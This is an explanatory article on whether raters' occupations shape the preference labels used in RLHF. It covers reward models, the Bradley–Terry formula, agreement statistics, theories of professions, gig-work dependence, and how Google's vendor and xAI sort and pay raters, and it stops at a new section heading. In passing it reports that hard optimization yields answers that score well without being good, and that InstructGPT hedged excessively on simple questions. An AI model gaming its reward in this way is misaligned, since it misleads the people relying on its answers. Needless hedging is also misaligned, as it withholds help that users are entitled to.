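# Do crowd raters, domain experts and contractors in different trades give AI models different training signals?

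## How raters' judgments train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A developer shows a person, called a rater, two answers to the same prompt, records which one the rater thinks is better, and repeats this many thousands of times. The developer then uses these records to train the model to give the kind of answer that raters chose. Raters range from casual online workers to physicians, lawyers and engineers. Some developers hire them directly, while others use vendors, which recruit, instruct and pay raters for them. This variety raises the questions of whether a rater's occupation affects their judgments and whether any effect carries over into the trained model.

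### From a rater's screen to a trained model

This training starts with the preference label, a record that a rater judged one answer better than another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that the AI company Anthropic gave its raters. A rater typed a message to a chatbot, read two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. The rater also indicated how strong the preference was. The researchers dropped comparisons at the weakest setting and counted all the others equally, so a strong preference had the same weight as a moderate one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that other projects also reduce a graded scale to a binary choice. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct,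 only better than the alternative shown.

Developers can't ask a person about every answer a model might write, so they train a second model, called a reward model, on preference labels to score answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full process for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The reward model then scored answers that the language model produced, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model close to its earlier version, because optimizing hard for a score tends to produce answers that score well without being good.

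That last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so any habits the raters had reached those prompts through the reward model. The effect was still large. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Developers still train reward models on human preferences. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that labels can also come from other AI systems or from automatic checks, and Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the known solution, and Gehrmann (2025) observes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench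 Coat* that reward models are less central there. Some developers also score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rater's own judgment therefore matters most in work where no program can check the result.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and the Elo scale

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$. The chance that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of the gap between them:

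$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 0.333), or 75%. Doubling the gap to 2.2 raises the chance to 90%. Adding five to every score doesn't change the chance, which depends only on the gap.

Training uses the formula in reverse, working from raters' choices back to scores. For each label, the training program computes the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's actual choice, and takes the negative logarithm as a penalty. With a gap of 1.1 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater picks A and 1.39 if the rater picks B. The program adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. If 75 of 100 raters pick A, the total is lowest at a gap of 1.1, so the share of raters who prefer an answer determines the gap between scores. In practice,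 a single pair seldom gets a hundred votes, so the reward model has to generalize from many different pairs. In the InstructGPT data, most pairs were labelled by only one person.

Rankings of chatbots usually express the same quantity on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Elo uses powers of ten instead of powers of *e* and divides the gap by 400. One unit of reward-model score therefore equals about 174 Elo points, as Bai and colleagues note. The gap of 1.1 becomes 191 points, and the chance of winning is still 75%. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an LMSYS update on a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, listed GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and an older version of GPT-4 at 1153. That 64-point lead means visitors should prefer the newer model about 59% of the time.

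Chess federations adjust a player's rating after every game, which gives recent games more weight. In the same update, LMSYS replaced this method with one Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes at once, and the average ratings hardly changed. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, still fits a Bradley–Terry model for its leaderboards. It also rescales the results and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step LMArena calls purely cosmetic.

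The formula has a term for each answer but none for the rater, so a developer who fits it to a mixed dataset treats a nurse's label and a programmer's label as interchangeable. This is the occupational homogeneity assumption, which holds that developers can pool raters' labels without regard to their occupations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting works.

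### Crowd raters, domain experts and contractors

The usual names for groups of raters can overlap because they describe different things. "Crowd rater" describes how a person was recruited, which was from an open online pool that required no particular occupation or credential. "Domain expert" describes a person's competence, meaning that the developer or vendor chose them for their training or work experience in the field they judge. "Contractor" describes the legal status of someone who works without an employment contract, regardless of what they know.

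One person can fit two of these categories. A physician who rates medical answers as a freelancer is both a domain expert and a contractor. If she also compares poems on an open platform, she is a crowd rater there, and still a contractor. The raters for InstructGPT were also hard to classify. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a vendor. They chose people using a screening test that measured how well candidates handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. These raters were more select than an open crowd, but they were not chosen for their trade or their expertise in a field.

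Whether crowd raters, domain experts and contractors give different signals is four separate questions. The first is whether raters recruited openly produce different labels from raters recruited by credential. The second is whether knowledge of the field changes a rater's judgment, and the third is whether the form of contract does. The fourth is whether occupation matters when the other three are held fixed, for example whether a lawyer and an engineer, both competent and both freelance, choose differently. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others. The fact that vendors sort raters by occupation does not show that the raters' labels differ or, if they do, that occupation is the reason.

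### Random error and systematic difference

Two raters can disagree because one made a mistake or because they want different things from an answer, and whether more data will help depends on which of these is the cause.

Suppose every rater prefers answer A but picks B a fifth of the time, through haste or a misreading. A single label is then right 80% of the time, and a majority of five independent raters is right 94% of the time. A reward model fitted to many such labels scores A about 1.4 units above B, so the noise shrinks the gap without reversing the order. In a study by Bai and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowd workers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. Yet the largest reward model, trained on crowd workers' data, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. This would be expected if part of the workers' disagreement with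 the researchers was noise that training averaged away, though the team suspected that the sample was a poor one.

Suppose that one group of raters picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. With 100 labels, the estimate of that share has a standard error of about five percentage points, and with 10,000 labels, about half a point. The extra labels bring the estimate closer to 65%, not to the 50% expected if length made no difference. The group's preference for length is systematic, and a reward model will reproduce it more faithfully the more data it has.

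Percentage agreement is the simplest of the standard statistics researchers use to measure how far raters agree. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so if each assigned those verdicts at random, they would still agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

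Correcting for chance agreement can change the result drastically. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item but a kappa of only 0.027, because nearly all the answers fell in a single category. Preference labels do not have this problem in the same form. Which answer a developer calls A is arbitrary, so a fair coin is a reasonable model of chance, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% gives 0.26, neither of which is high.

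The usual measure for numerical scores is the intraclass correlation, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Suppose one rater scores three answers 2, 5 and 8 out of ten, and another scores them 4, 7 and 10. The variance between answers is 9 and the variance between the two raters' averages is 2, so the correlation is 9/(9 + 2), or 0.82. A second version, called "consistency", ignores a constant offset between raters and equals 1 here. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both, because a consistency figure higher than the first is a sign of a systematic difference between raters.

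In that example, the second rater scores every answer two points higher than the first, but both rank the three answers in the same order, so they would make the same pairwise choices. A difference in severity alone therefore doesn't change preference labels. A systematic difference between raters affects a reward model trained on those labels only if it changes which answer people pick, or how often they pick it, as a taste for length or caution would.

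Agreement figures alone cannot show whether disagreement is within groups of raters or between them. In the obstetric example, one doctor calls 60% of the traces abnormal, while two colleagues call 30% abnormal. This is within-group disagreement, because all three belong to the same profession. A between-group difference is a gap between two groups' average judgments of the same material, and researchers have to measure it against the spread within each group.

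### Rival explanations and the ideal test

If a developer compares labels from crowd raters with labels from engineers and finds a gap, occupation is one of at least five possible causes.

The two pools of raters may have judged different prompts. This is almost unavoidable in a setup like Anthropic's, where raters wrote their own messages and then judged the replies. An engineer who asks about bridges and a student who asks about films will produce different labels even if their tastes are identical. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the customers' interests also shaped the data.

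Expert and crowd raters may have worked under different instructions or for different vendors, and different instructions could explain a gap between their judgments. Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed guidance and answered questions in a shared chat room. They had raters put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also suspected that telling raters to reward humility about what one knows had contributed to InstructGPT's excessive hedging on simple questions.

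How raters are paid may also affect their judgments. Anthropic's team found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that pays by the task, produced data much faster. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that shape preference labels, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Experts may well make the same mistake when they are rushed.

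Finally, raters choose whether to take the work, and developers choose which raters to use. The engineers who sign up to rate chatbots are therefore not a random sample of engineers. When Anthropic reviewed its pool, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, and it kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. With so few people, one person's quirks can be mistaken for a group's preferences. Selection also doesn't always have the expected effect. A second set of InstructGPT raters, from the same vendors but without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened team did.

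The ideal test would rule out these rival explanations. Raters with known occupations would judge the same answers to the same prompts, under the same instructions and for the same pay. Each occupation would need several raters, because a difference between one lawyer and one engineer could reflect the individuals rather than their trades. To see whether the difference carries over into training, researchers would fit a separate reward model to each group's labels, with equal amounts of data, and compare the models. They could not assign people to professions at random, however, so the temperament that leads someone into law might still explain a difference that looks like the effect of legal work.

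Ouyang and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The groups were not based on occupation, so the drop of about three points shows how much accuracy falls when a reward model is applied to new raters. A gap between professions would have to be larger than that to suggest occupation as an explanation.

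## Occupations as sources of skill, autonomy and status

Any two groups will differ on something, so a gap between lawyers' labels and engineers' labels means more if there was a reason to expect it. Sociologists offer several reasons why people in different occupations might judge the same thing differently. Training teaches people to notice particular features. Working conditions, especially how much workers decide for themselves, may change what they value. People in high-status occupations also have an interest in protecting that status. Most of this theory concerns careers that last for decades, whereas many raters work part-time through online platforms, where occupation may matter less.

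### How professions teach people to see

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) starts from the problems that professions compete to handle. Abbott calls a profession's accepted control over a type of problem its jurisdiction. Heavy drinking, for example, can be a sin to the clergy, a crime to the police and a disease to physicians, and each group has at some time claimed jurisdiction over it. To hold a jurisdiction, a profession needs abstract knowledge as well as practical technique. Its members use this knowledge first to classify a case, which determines the relevant facts, and then to reason about it and decide what to do.

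Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot about a cracked retaining wall. An engineer judging the reply would probably check whether it covers drainage and load, while a lawyer would check whether it covers who is liable if the wall falls on the neighbour's car. If one answer covers drainage and another covers liability, the two raters may prefer different answers without either being mistaken. On Abbott's account, then, raters from different professions should differ from one another as well as from laypeople.

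In *Professional Vision* (1994), the linguist Charles Goodwin studied how people learn to classify in this way. He analysed videotapes of archaeologists making maps and of lawyers presenting the recording of police officers beating Rodney King. The archaeologists used three practices. They coded what they saw by sorting it into their profession's categories, such as the standard names for soil colours. They highlighted features, for instance by scratching a line with a trowel around a dark patch where a post had once stood. A novice would see only dirt there. They also produced maps and charts that other archaeologists could read.

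In the courtroom, lawyers used the same practices on a recording that most viewers thought they understood. Four white officers stood trial in 1992 for beating King, a Black motorist they had stopped for speeding. The prosecutors assumed that jurors could see for themselves what had happened. The defence called an expert on police training, who divided the beating into separate uses of force, with pauses in which the officers assessed whether King was still resisting. Under this coding, small movements of King's body counted as signs of aggression. The jury convicted none of the four officers.

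The trial is a reason not to treat expert judgment as simply more accurate. A professional's categories can help people notice details that others miss, but they can also lead people to discount what is in plain view. The jurors were laypeople, and the defence taught them its way of seeing the tape during the trial, so some of the difference between experts and others may disappear once somebody explains what to look for. It is unclear how much, because Goodwin analysed how people argued over the tape and did not count how often trained and untrained viewers disagreed.

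A rubric is one way to pass on a profession's categories. Goodwin's *Practices of Color Classification in Professional Discourse* (1999) describes how archaeologists hold a dab of moist earth against a colour chart and write the matching code on a form. A shared scheme makes observations of different things comparable. A rubric should have a similar effect on raters, so a nurse and a programmer who both check whether an answer names its source will mostly agree. But even the colour chart takes practice to use, and a criterion such as "the dose is safe" is useless to someone who doesn't know the safe dose. A rubric should therefore reduce differences between occupations only on criteria that anyone can check.

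### How working conditions shape values

Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler studied how a job affects a person's thinking outside work. They measured how much self-direction each job allowed, based on how complex, closely supervised and routine the work was. In 1964 they surveyed about 3,100 employed American men, and ten years later they interviewed nearly 700 of them again. Both times they tested what they called intellectual flexibility. As part of the test, they asked the men what a person should consider when choosing between two locations for a hamburger stand, and counted how often each man simply agreed with statements the interviewer read out.

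Their 1978 paper, *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, reported that complex work made men more intellectually flexible, even after allowing for how flexible they had been a decade earlier. The effect of the job was about a quarter as large as the effect of earlier flexibility. Flexible men also moved into more complex work over time. In *Class and Conformity* (1969), Kohn had made a similar argument about values. Fathers whose jobs let them use their own judgment tended to want their children to think for themselves, while fathers under close supervision put more weight on obedience.

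If these results apply to raters, a software architect and a data-entry clerk might differ in how readily they accept a developer's instructions about what makes a good answer. Given the one-to-four ratio, though, much of any such difference would probably predate the job.

Sociologists had long grouped workers into a few broad classes, such as professionals, managers and manual workers. Kim Weeden and David Grusky's *The Case for a New Class Map* (2005) used large US surveys to compare these classes with more than a hundred detailed occupations, and found that the detailed occupations better predicted people's attitudes, lifestyles and life chances. Some improvement was inevitable, because splitting a category can never reduce the variation it accounts for, but Weeden and Grusky judged the improvement large enough to justify the extra categories. They argue that people choose occupations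 that suit them, and are then shaped by training together, working alongside colleagues and sharing economic interests.

Treating "domain experts" as a single category can hide differences between professions. Suppose lawyers prefer the more cautious of two answers 60% of the time and engineers 40% of the time. A pool with equal numbers of each would choose the cautious answer 50% of the time, as would a pool of people with no preference. A study comparing "experts" with crowd raters could therefore find no difference even though both professions differed from the crowd.

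### Occupation in online freelance work

Lawyers and engineers have schools, colleagues and professional bodies that help maintain their habits, while a freelancer who finds work through a website may have none of these close at hand. For *Occupational Diversity and Stratification in Platform Work*, Kim, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) followed 108 online freelancers in five occupational categories over time. They found that a person's occupation affected how well they could interpret and handle the platform's system of management, with consequences for how they presented themselves, how much flexibility they had, how they built their skills and whether they could keep platform work going. They object to treating platform workers as one homogeneous group, as researchers have often done.

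Occupational stratification is the sorting of workers by occupation into layers that differ in pay, autonomy and standing. Kim and colleagues use the term "platformic occupational stratification" to describe how a platform's control over its workers interacts with the demands of each trade, so that uniform rules can have unequal effects. In a hypothetical case, a profile page with room for a portfolio is more useful to an illustrator than to a bookkeeper whose past work is confidential. This would imply that raters who get the same screen and rules from a vendor can still have different working conditions.

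The five categories average about 22 people each (108 in total), which is enough to describe how experiences differ but too few to estimate precisely how large the differences are. In *Marginalization in the Future of Work*, Munoz (2023) drew on more than 400 interview and survey responses and found, compatibly, that Upwork reinforced stereotypes about gender, race and occupation. This is probably not independent support, because the two works may well describe the same people. Munoz also followed 108 freelancers, and was supervised by Steve Sawyer, one of Kim's co-authors.

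Separate research on pay supports the view that occupations remain distinct online. *The global polarisation of remote work* (2021) grouped online jobs into 46 occupations and found that their skill requirements formed recognizable clusters with different hourly wages. Its regression also controlled for the number of applicants per project, the size of each occupation's market and the education it required. The researchers concluded that skills determine wages, which is a strong claim to base on a correlation across 46 occupations. Still, the pattern suggests that online workers are not all interchangeable. Vendors also pay raters in different fields different rates.

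### Dependence on platform income

Two raters in the same occupation can be in very different positions if only one of them needs the money. For *Dependence and precarity in the platform economy*, Schor, Attwood-Charles and colleagues (2020) interviewed 112 people, mostly in the Boston area, who earned money through seven platforms, including Uber, Airbnb and TaskRabbit (a site for odd jobs). A quarter of them depended wholly or mainly on this income, 42% depended on it in part, and a third treated it as extra. Those who treated it as extra were more satisfied, generally earned more per hour and had more control over their work.

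The interviews suggest how this happens. An engineering student on TaskRabbit accepted only about three jobs a month and charged $75 to $150 an hour, depending on how unpleasant the task was. Another TaskRabbit worker, who needed to fill his day, charged less than average and took nearly everything he was offered. A courier who delivered food for spare cash ignored the company's rules on insulated bags and cheerful stickers and still had a 4.9 rating. Couriers who depended on deliveries for their living accepted almost every request, including ones they expected to go badly.

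One man in the study had lost a software job that paid $200,000 a year, and once took a TaskRabbit delivery that worked out at $10 an hour. He presumably knew as much about software as before, but he could no longer afford to refuse bad work. A person can therefore bring the skills of an autonomous occupation to a platform without the autonomy, although Kohn and Schooler's theory tends to join the two.

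In a later article, *Dependence and Heterogeneity in the Platform Labour Force*, Schor (2021) argues that fear of losing work makes a platform's technological control more effective. Workers with another job, a pension or a partner's income have less to fear from losing platform work. *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, which draws on food delivery and cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, likewise argues that a platform's power over workers depends on their wider circumstances. The same could be true of rating. If a vendor dismisses raters who often disagree with the majority, a rater who needs the money has more reason to guess what the majority will say than a physician who has a hospital salary and rates answers on the side.

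It is uncertain how far the dependence argument extends to raters. Schor and colleagues excluded crowd work, and their respondents were young, with nearly three-quarters holding a degree. They also note that dependence might partly be a proxy for social class, a possibility they could not rule out with so few people on each platform.

The people who do each kind of platform work also differ in ways unrelated to their training. In *The Winners and The Losers of the Platform Economy*, Hoang, Blank and Quan-Haase analysed a 2016 Pew Research Center survey of 4,579 US adults, 24% of whom had earned money through a platform in the past year. Women had more than three times men's odds of doing house cleaning or laundry, while men were more likely to drive for ride-hailing services. Younger people were more likely to do online tasks, and college graduates had the highest odds of doing miscellaneous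 work such as legal services or babysitting. The researchers call this uneven distribution of demographic groups across occupations occupational segregation. They attribute it to ideas about who is suitable for a job and to workers' own choices.

Occupational segregation makes any comparison of raters by trade harder to interpret. If the programmers in a pool are mostly men in their twenties and the nurses are mostly women in their forties, a gap between their labels could come from age or gender. A researcher would need to compare programmers and nurses of similar age and the same gender, which leaves few raters to compare in a small pool.

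This research doesn't make clear how many raters depend on the money. In the Pew data, people who could live comfortably without their platform income had 3.7 times the odds of doing online tasks. But *How welfare states influence online platform work in Europe* says that workers in low-skilled jobs such as data entry and photo tagging typically take the work out of financial need, while high-skilled workers more often want flexibility or experience. The two accounts may be compatible, because the Pew survey put coding, data entry and paid questionnaires into one category. A salaried programmer and a person who fills in questionnaires to pay the rent would both count as doing online tasks.

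### Reasons to expect smaller differences

Platforms may reduce the differences between occupations. *Platform-mediated Markets, Online Freelance Workers and Deconstructed Identities* reports on a panel of 50 Upwork freelancers in administrative, creative and technical work. Upwork gave them all the same kind of profile, built around skills, client feedback and a rating, and the freelancers treated managing that rating as a central part of their working identity. The researchers call this "deconstructed identity", because the platform keeps the parts of a person that help it match workers to jobs and leaves out much of the rest. Rating AI answers could have a similar effect, because every rater sees the same two answers and the same guidelines, and people who want to keep the work will learn what the vendor rewards.

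This panel can't show whether platforms reduce differences between trades. Only seven technical workers took part in the second round of interviews. Participation also fell unevenly, from 32 to 19 among administrative freelancers but only from 28 to 24 among creative ones, and the people who dropped out may have had the worst experiences.

Research on legal work is evidence against flattening, at least for inequality. *Platforms as inequality regimes* (2025) followed freelancers who provided legal services through a platform and found that the disadvantages of the conventional legal profession, especially those related to gender, became larger there. But a platform might preserve or widen a profession's inequalities while making its members' judgments more alike. The research on identity and inequality concerns how platforms treat workers rather than their skills, and a radiologist with a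 standardized profile can still spot a fracture that a copywriter would miss.

Developers can also waste expertise they have paid for. For *The Deskilling of Domain Experts in AI Development* (2022), Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan interviewed 68 AI developers, many of whom were building systems for fields such as health and farming. The developers depended on field workers' knowledge but often treated those workers only as data collectors, and blamed them for poor data instead of asking them what the data meant. Deskilling here means that the system gave workers no way to contribute what they knew, not that they forgot it.

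A preference label can have the same defect. A physician might have to choose between two answers, one recommending twice the safe dose and the other three times. She would pick the first, as an attentive layperson might, but the label would not record her most valuable judgment, that nobody should follow either answer. If developers collect only such choices, experts and crowd raters may produce similar labels even when they judge the answers very differently. A written explanation or a suitable rubric would preserve more of what the expert knows, so the deskilling argument is about how developers use experts, not whether experts differ.

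Another objection is that conventional occupational categories fit platform work badly. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) makes this argument with early evidence from freelancers in Kenya. People who call themselves freelance writers may work on marketing copy, research, editing, search-engine text or administration, and may spend a good part of their time applying for jobs. Abbott had observed something similar in ordinary workplaces, where people take on parts of one another's jobs and the official boundaries between professions blur.

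Inaccurate job titles make real differences between occupations look smaller. Suppose that writers and programmers differ by ten percentage points in how often they prefer the shorter answer. If a fifth of the people under each title actually do the other job, the measured gap falls to six points. A study that finds no difference between job titles may therefore show only that the titles are uninformative. The problem should be milder for occupations with long training and licences, such as medicine and law, than for "virtual assistant" or "content creator". Abbott's and Goodwin's theories also give the strongest reasons to expect a difference for occupations with long training and licences.

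### Three predictions about preference labels

These studies examined soil samples, courtroom arguments, attitudes and the experience of gig work. No participant compared two chatbot answers, so any prediction about preference labels is an inference. The theories could be right about careers and wrong about rating, but they are specific enough to test.

If skill matters, domain experts should choose differently from crowd raters mainly when one answer has a flaw that only people with training would notice. The gap should be small when the answers differ in tone or clarity, or when experts judge matters outside their field. It should also narrow if someone points out the flaw to the crowd raters, as the defence's expert pointed things out to the King jury. Averaging over all pairs would hide much of this. Suppose that 30% of pairs contain such a flaw, that experts choose the sound answer in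 90% of those pairs and crowd raters in 55%, and that the two groups choose alike on the rest. The groups would differ by 35 percentage points on the pairs with a flaw but by only 10.5 points overall.

If autonomy at work affects how people rate, raters from self-directed occupations should change their labels less when the instructions change. A researcher could test this by giving every group the same pairs of answers and telling half of each group to favour brevity and the other half to favour thoroughness. If clerks chose the shorter answer 75% of the time under the first instruction and 35% under the second, a shift of 40 percentage points, architects should shift by less. The researcher would also have to ask how much each rater relied on the income from rating. If architects who live off rating work are as compliant as clerks who do, Schor's account of dependence fits better than Kohn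 and Schooler's account of occupation. Including pharmacists could help separate the effects of skill and autonomy, because they have years of training but work under strict rules.

Status should matter most when an answer concerns work that a profession claims as its own. If two answers to a simple legal question are equally accurate, but one explains how to handle the matter alone and the other recommends seeing a lawyer, Abbott's theory implies that lawyers have an interest in the second. Members of a high-status profession would therefore be expected to favour referral to their own profession more than outsiders do. Lawyers might also favour referral because they know how simple matters go wrong, so the test should use questions that independent specialists agree a person can safely handle without help. Lawyers and physicians should each judge both legal and medical answers. If lawyers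 favoured referral only in law and physicians only in medicine, professional interest would be a plausible explanation, because general caution would show up in both fields.

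## How AI companies sort and pay their raters

Testing those predictions on real training data requires knowing who judged which answers. AI companies disclose little about this, so most of the evidence comes from job listings, news reports and the raters themselves. As of late 2026, these sources describe a layered workforce. Near the bottom, people earn around $15 an hour for comparing search results or checking a chatbot's facts. At the top, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

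Job titles are a poor guide to a rater's layer. In November 2026 the vendor Mercor invited the science journalist Horgan to join its "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces the email. Horgan would count as a domain expert if he judged science writing, but not if he judged general reasoning.

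### The division of tasks

Raters in the lower-paid layers mostly judge material that already exists. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. One interviewee compared the results of two versions of Google's search algorithm side by side. Another checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task.

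Better-paid raters more often set the standard that others judge by. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some wrote rubrics, and others graded those rubrics or used them to score chatbots' answers. Some wrote "golden outputs" (ideal answers) or explained the reasoning behind an ideal answer step by step. Vendors also asked for "stumpers", requests that a current model fails to fulfil.

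The most elaborate projects simulated whole workplaces. Teams of lawyers, bankers, teachers or consultants played the staff of an invented company and produced a hundred or more files, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. One company was a mining firm deciding whether to move into data centres. A second team then used the files to devise tasks that a model would fail, and wrote rubrics and ideal answers for those tasks.

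Vendors often match tasks to trades. Futurism mentions a video editor who captions and rates video clips for Mercor. But the matching can fail. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, used their expertise for one task, and then given them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A business specialist complained that a reviewer who didn't know the subject had marked down their answer, and that managers preferred them to do more tasks instead of appealing.

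Until late 2024, Google encouraged its raters to pass specialized answers to someone with more knowledge, but it then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Under such a rule, a label on an answer about chemotherapy might mean only that the rater found the prose clear, and a developer who pools the labels could easily mistake it for a medical judgment.

The different groups of raters are hard to compare because they do different tasks. A crowd rater who chooses between two answers provides a single judgment, while a physician who writes a 20-item rubric provides a standard that a developer can apply to thousands of answers. Their work would affect a model differently even if they agreed about every answer.

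### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, supplies raters to Google. Its "generalist raters" had long assessed search results. According to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, in 2023 the company also began using a group it called "super raters" to work on Google's AI products. One of the first 25 was Ricardo Levario, a former elementary-school worker whom a LinkedIn recruiter had contacted while looking for teachers. He graded and rewrote AI answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

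*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that generalists started at $16 an hour, while super raters earned $20 or more for the same kind of work because they usually had master's or doctoral degrees. Pay also depended on who employed the rater. According to HR Grapevine (2025), super raters hired directly reportedly earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22, which could be little more than a generalist's pay.

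Some raters worked under strict supervision. One GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected 97% accuracy but offered almost no training, and that its written guidance did not cover the range of answers raters saw. Vendors often measure accuracy by comparing raters' answers on test items with a reference answer. If GlobalLogic did this, the target would have added to the pressure to conform that raters already faced because they needed the income.

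These tiers come closer than most to the ideal test, because people with and without advanced degrees did similar work for the same client. Comparing their labels on identical answers would show whether the better-educated group judged differently. The comparison would not isolate the effect of occupation, because a teacher and a biologist could both be super raters, and pay also differed. Neither Google nor GlobalLogic appears to have published such a comparison.

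The pool of raters also changed quickly. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters on the project in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, and Outlook Business later reported more than 200 dismissals within two months. A model trained on labels from January would have learned from partly different people than one trained on labels from September, even if the job titles and client were the same.

### xAI's turn to specialists

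Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, hires many of its raters itself and calls them tutors. On 12 September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of them. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reported that the data annotation team shrank from 1,500 people to about 1,000. xAI told the dismissed tutors by email that "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025). Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reported that xAI promised at the same time to expand its specialist team tenfold.

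The night before, xAI had asked the team to take tests in areas such as coding, finance and medicine, to sort them by their strengths and interests. The deadline was the next morning, and more than 200 people finished. It is unclear how far the results determined who stayed. A test at such short notice would select partly for people who were free that evening.

xAI's *AI Tutor (Full-Time)* listing offered generalists $35 to $65 an hour to label text, audio and video and complete writing assignments. Applicants needed good English and research skills but no degree. Its *Model Behavior Tutor* listing (2026) offered $50 to $70 an hour to people with published analytical work, academic training in a rigorous field and a strong forecasting record. Their tasks included finding hidden assumptions in Grok's answers, writing examples of careful reasoning and helping to define principles for the model.

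Rates for technical specialists overlapped with those for generalists. xAI's *Tutor* (2026), a listing for competition mathematics, offered $45 to $75, and the bottom of that range was below the top generalist rate. xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026), for software engineers, and *3D Tutor* (2026) both offered $60 to $100. The generalist and Model Behavior posts had fixed hours, from 9:00 to 5:30, so specialists could not always choose when to work.

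Recruitment of professionals continued into 2026. In March, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) described xAI listings for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed investing. The company also sought accountants, scientists and comedians. On 3 June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that xAI had paused hiring such specialists, citing people with knowledge of the matter.

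The freeze may not have covered every kind of tutor. Five days later, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026) reported new recruitment for Chinese-language work. On 9 June, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) cited an internal note about a new head for the human data team, which still included hundreds of specialists in subjects from finance to science. The size of the specialist team before the promised expansion is not public, so it is unclear whether the team ever grew tenfold.

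This episode is good evidence that xAI treated generalists and specialists as different inputs, but poor evidence about the quality of either group's labels. The company never published a comparison, and a pause in hiring could mean that specialists had disappointed it, that it had enough of them, or that it wanted to save money.

### Working for Mercor

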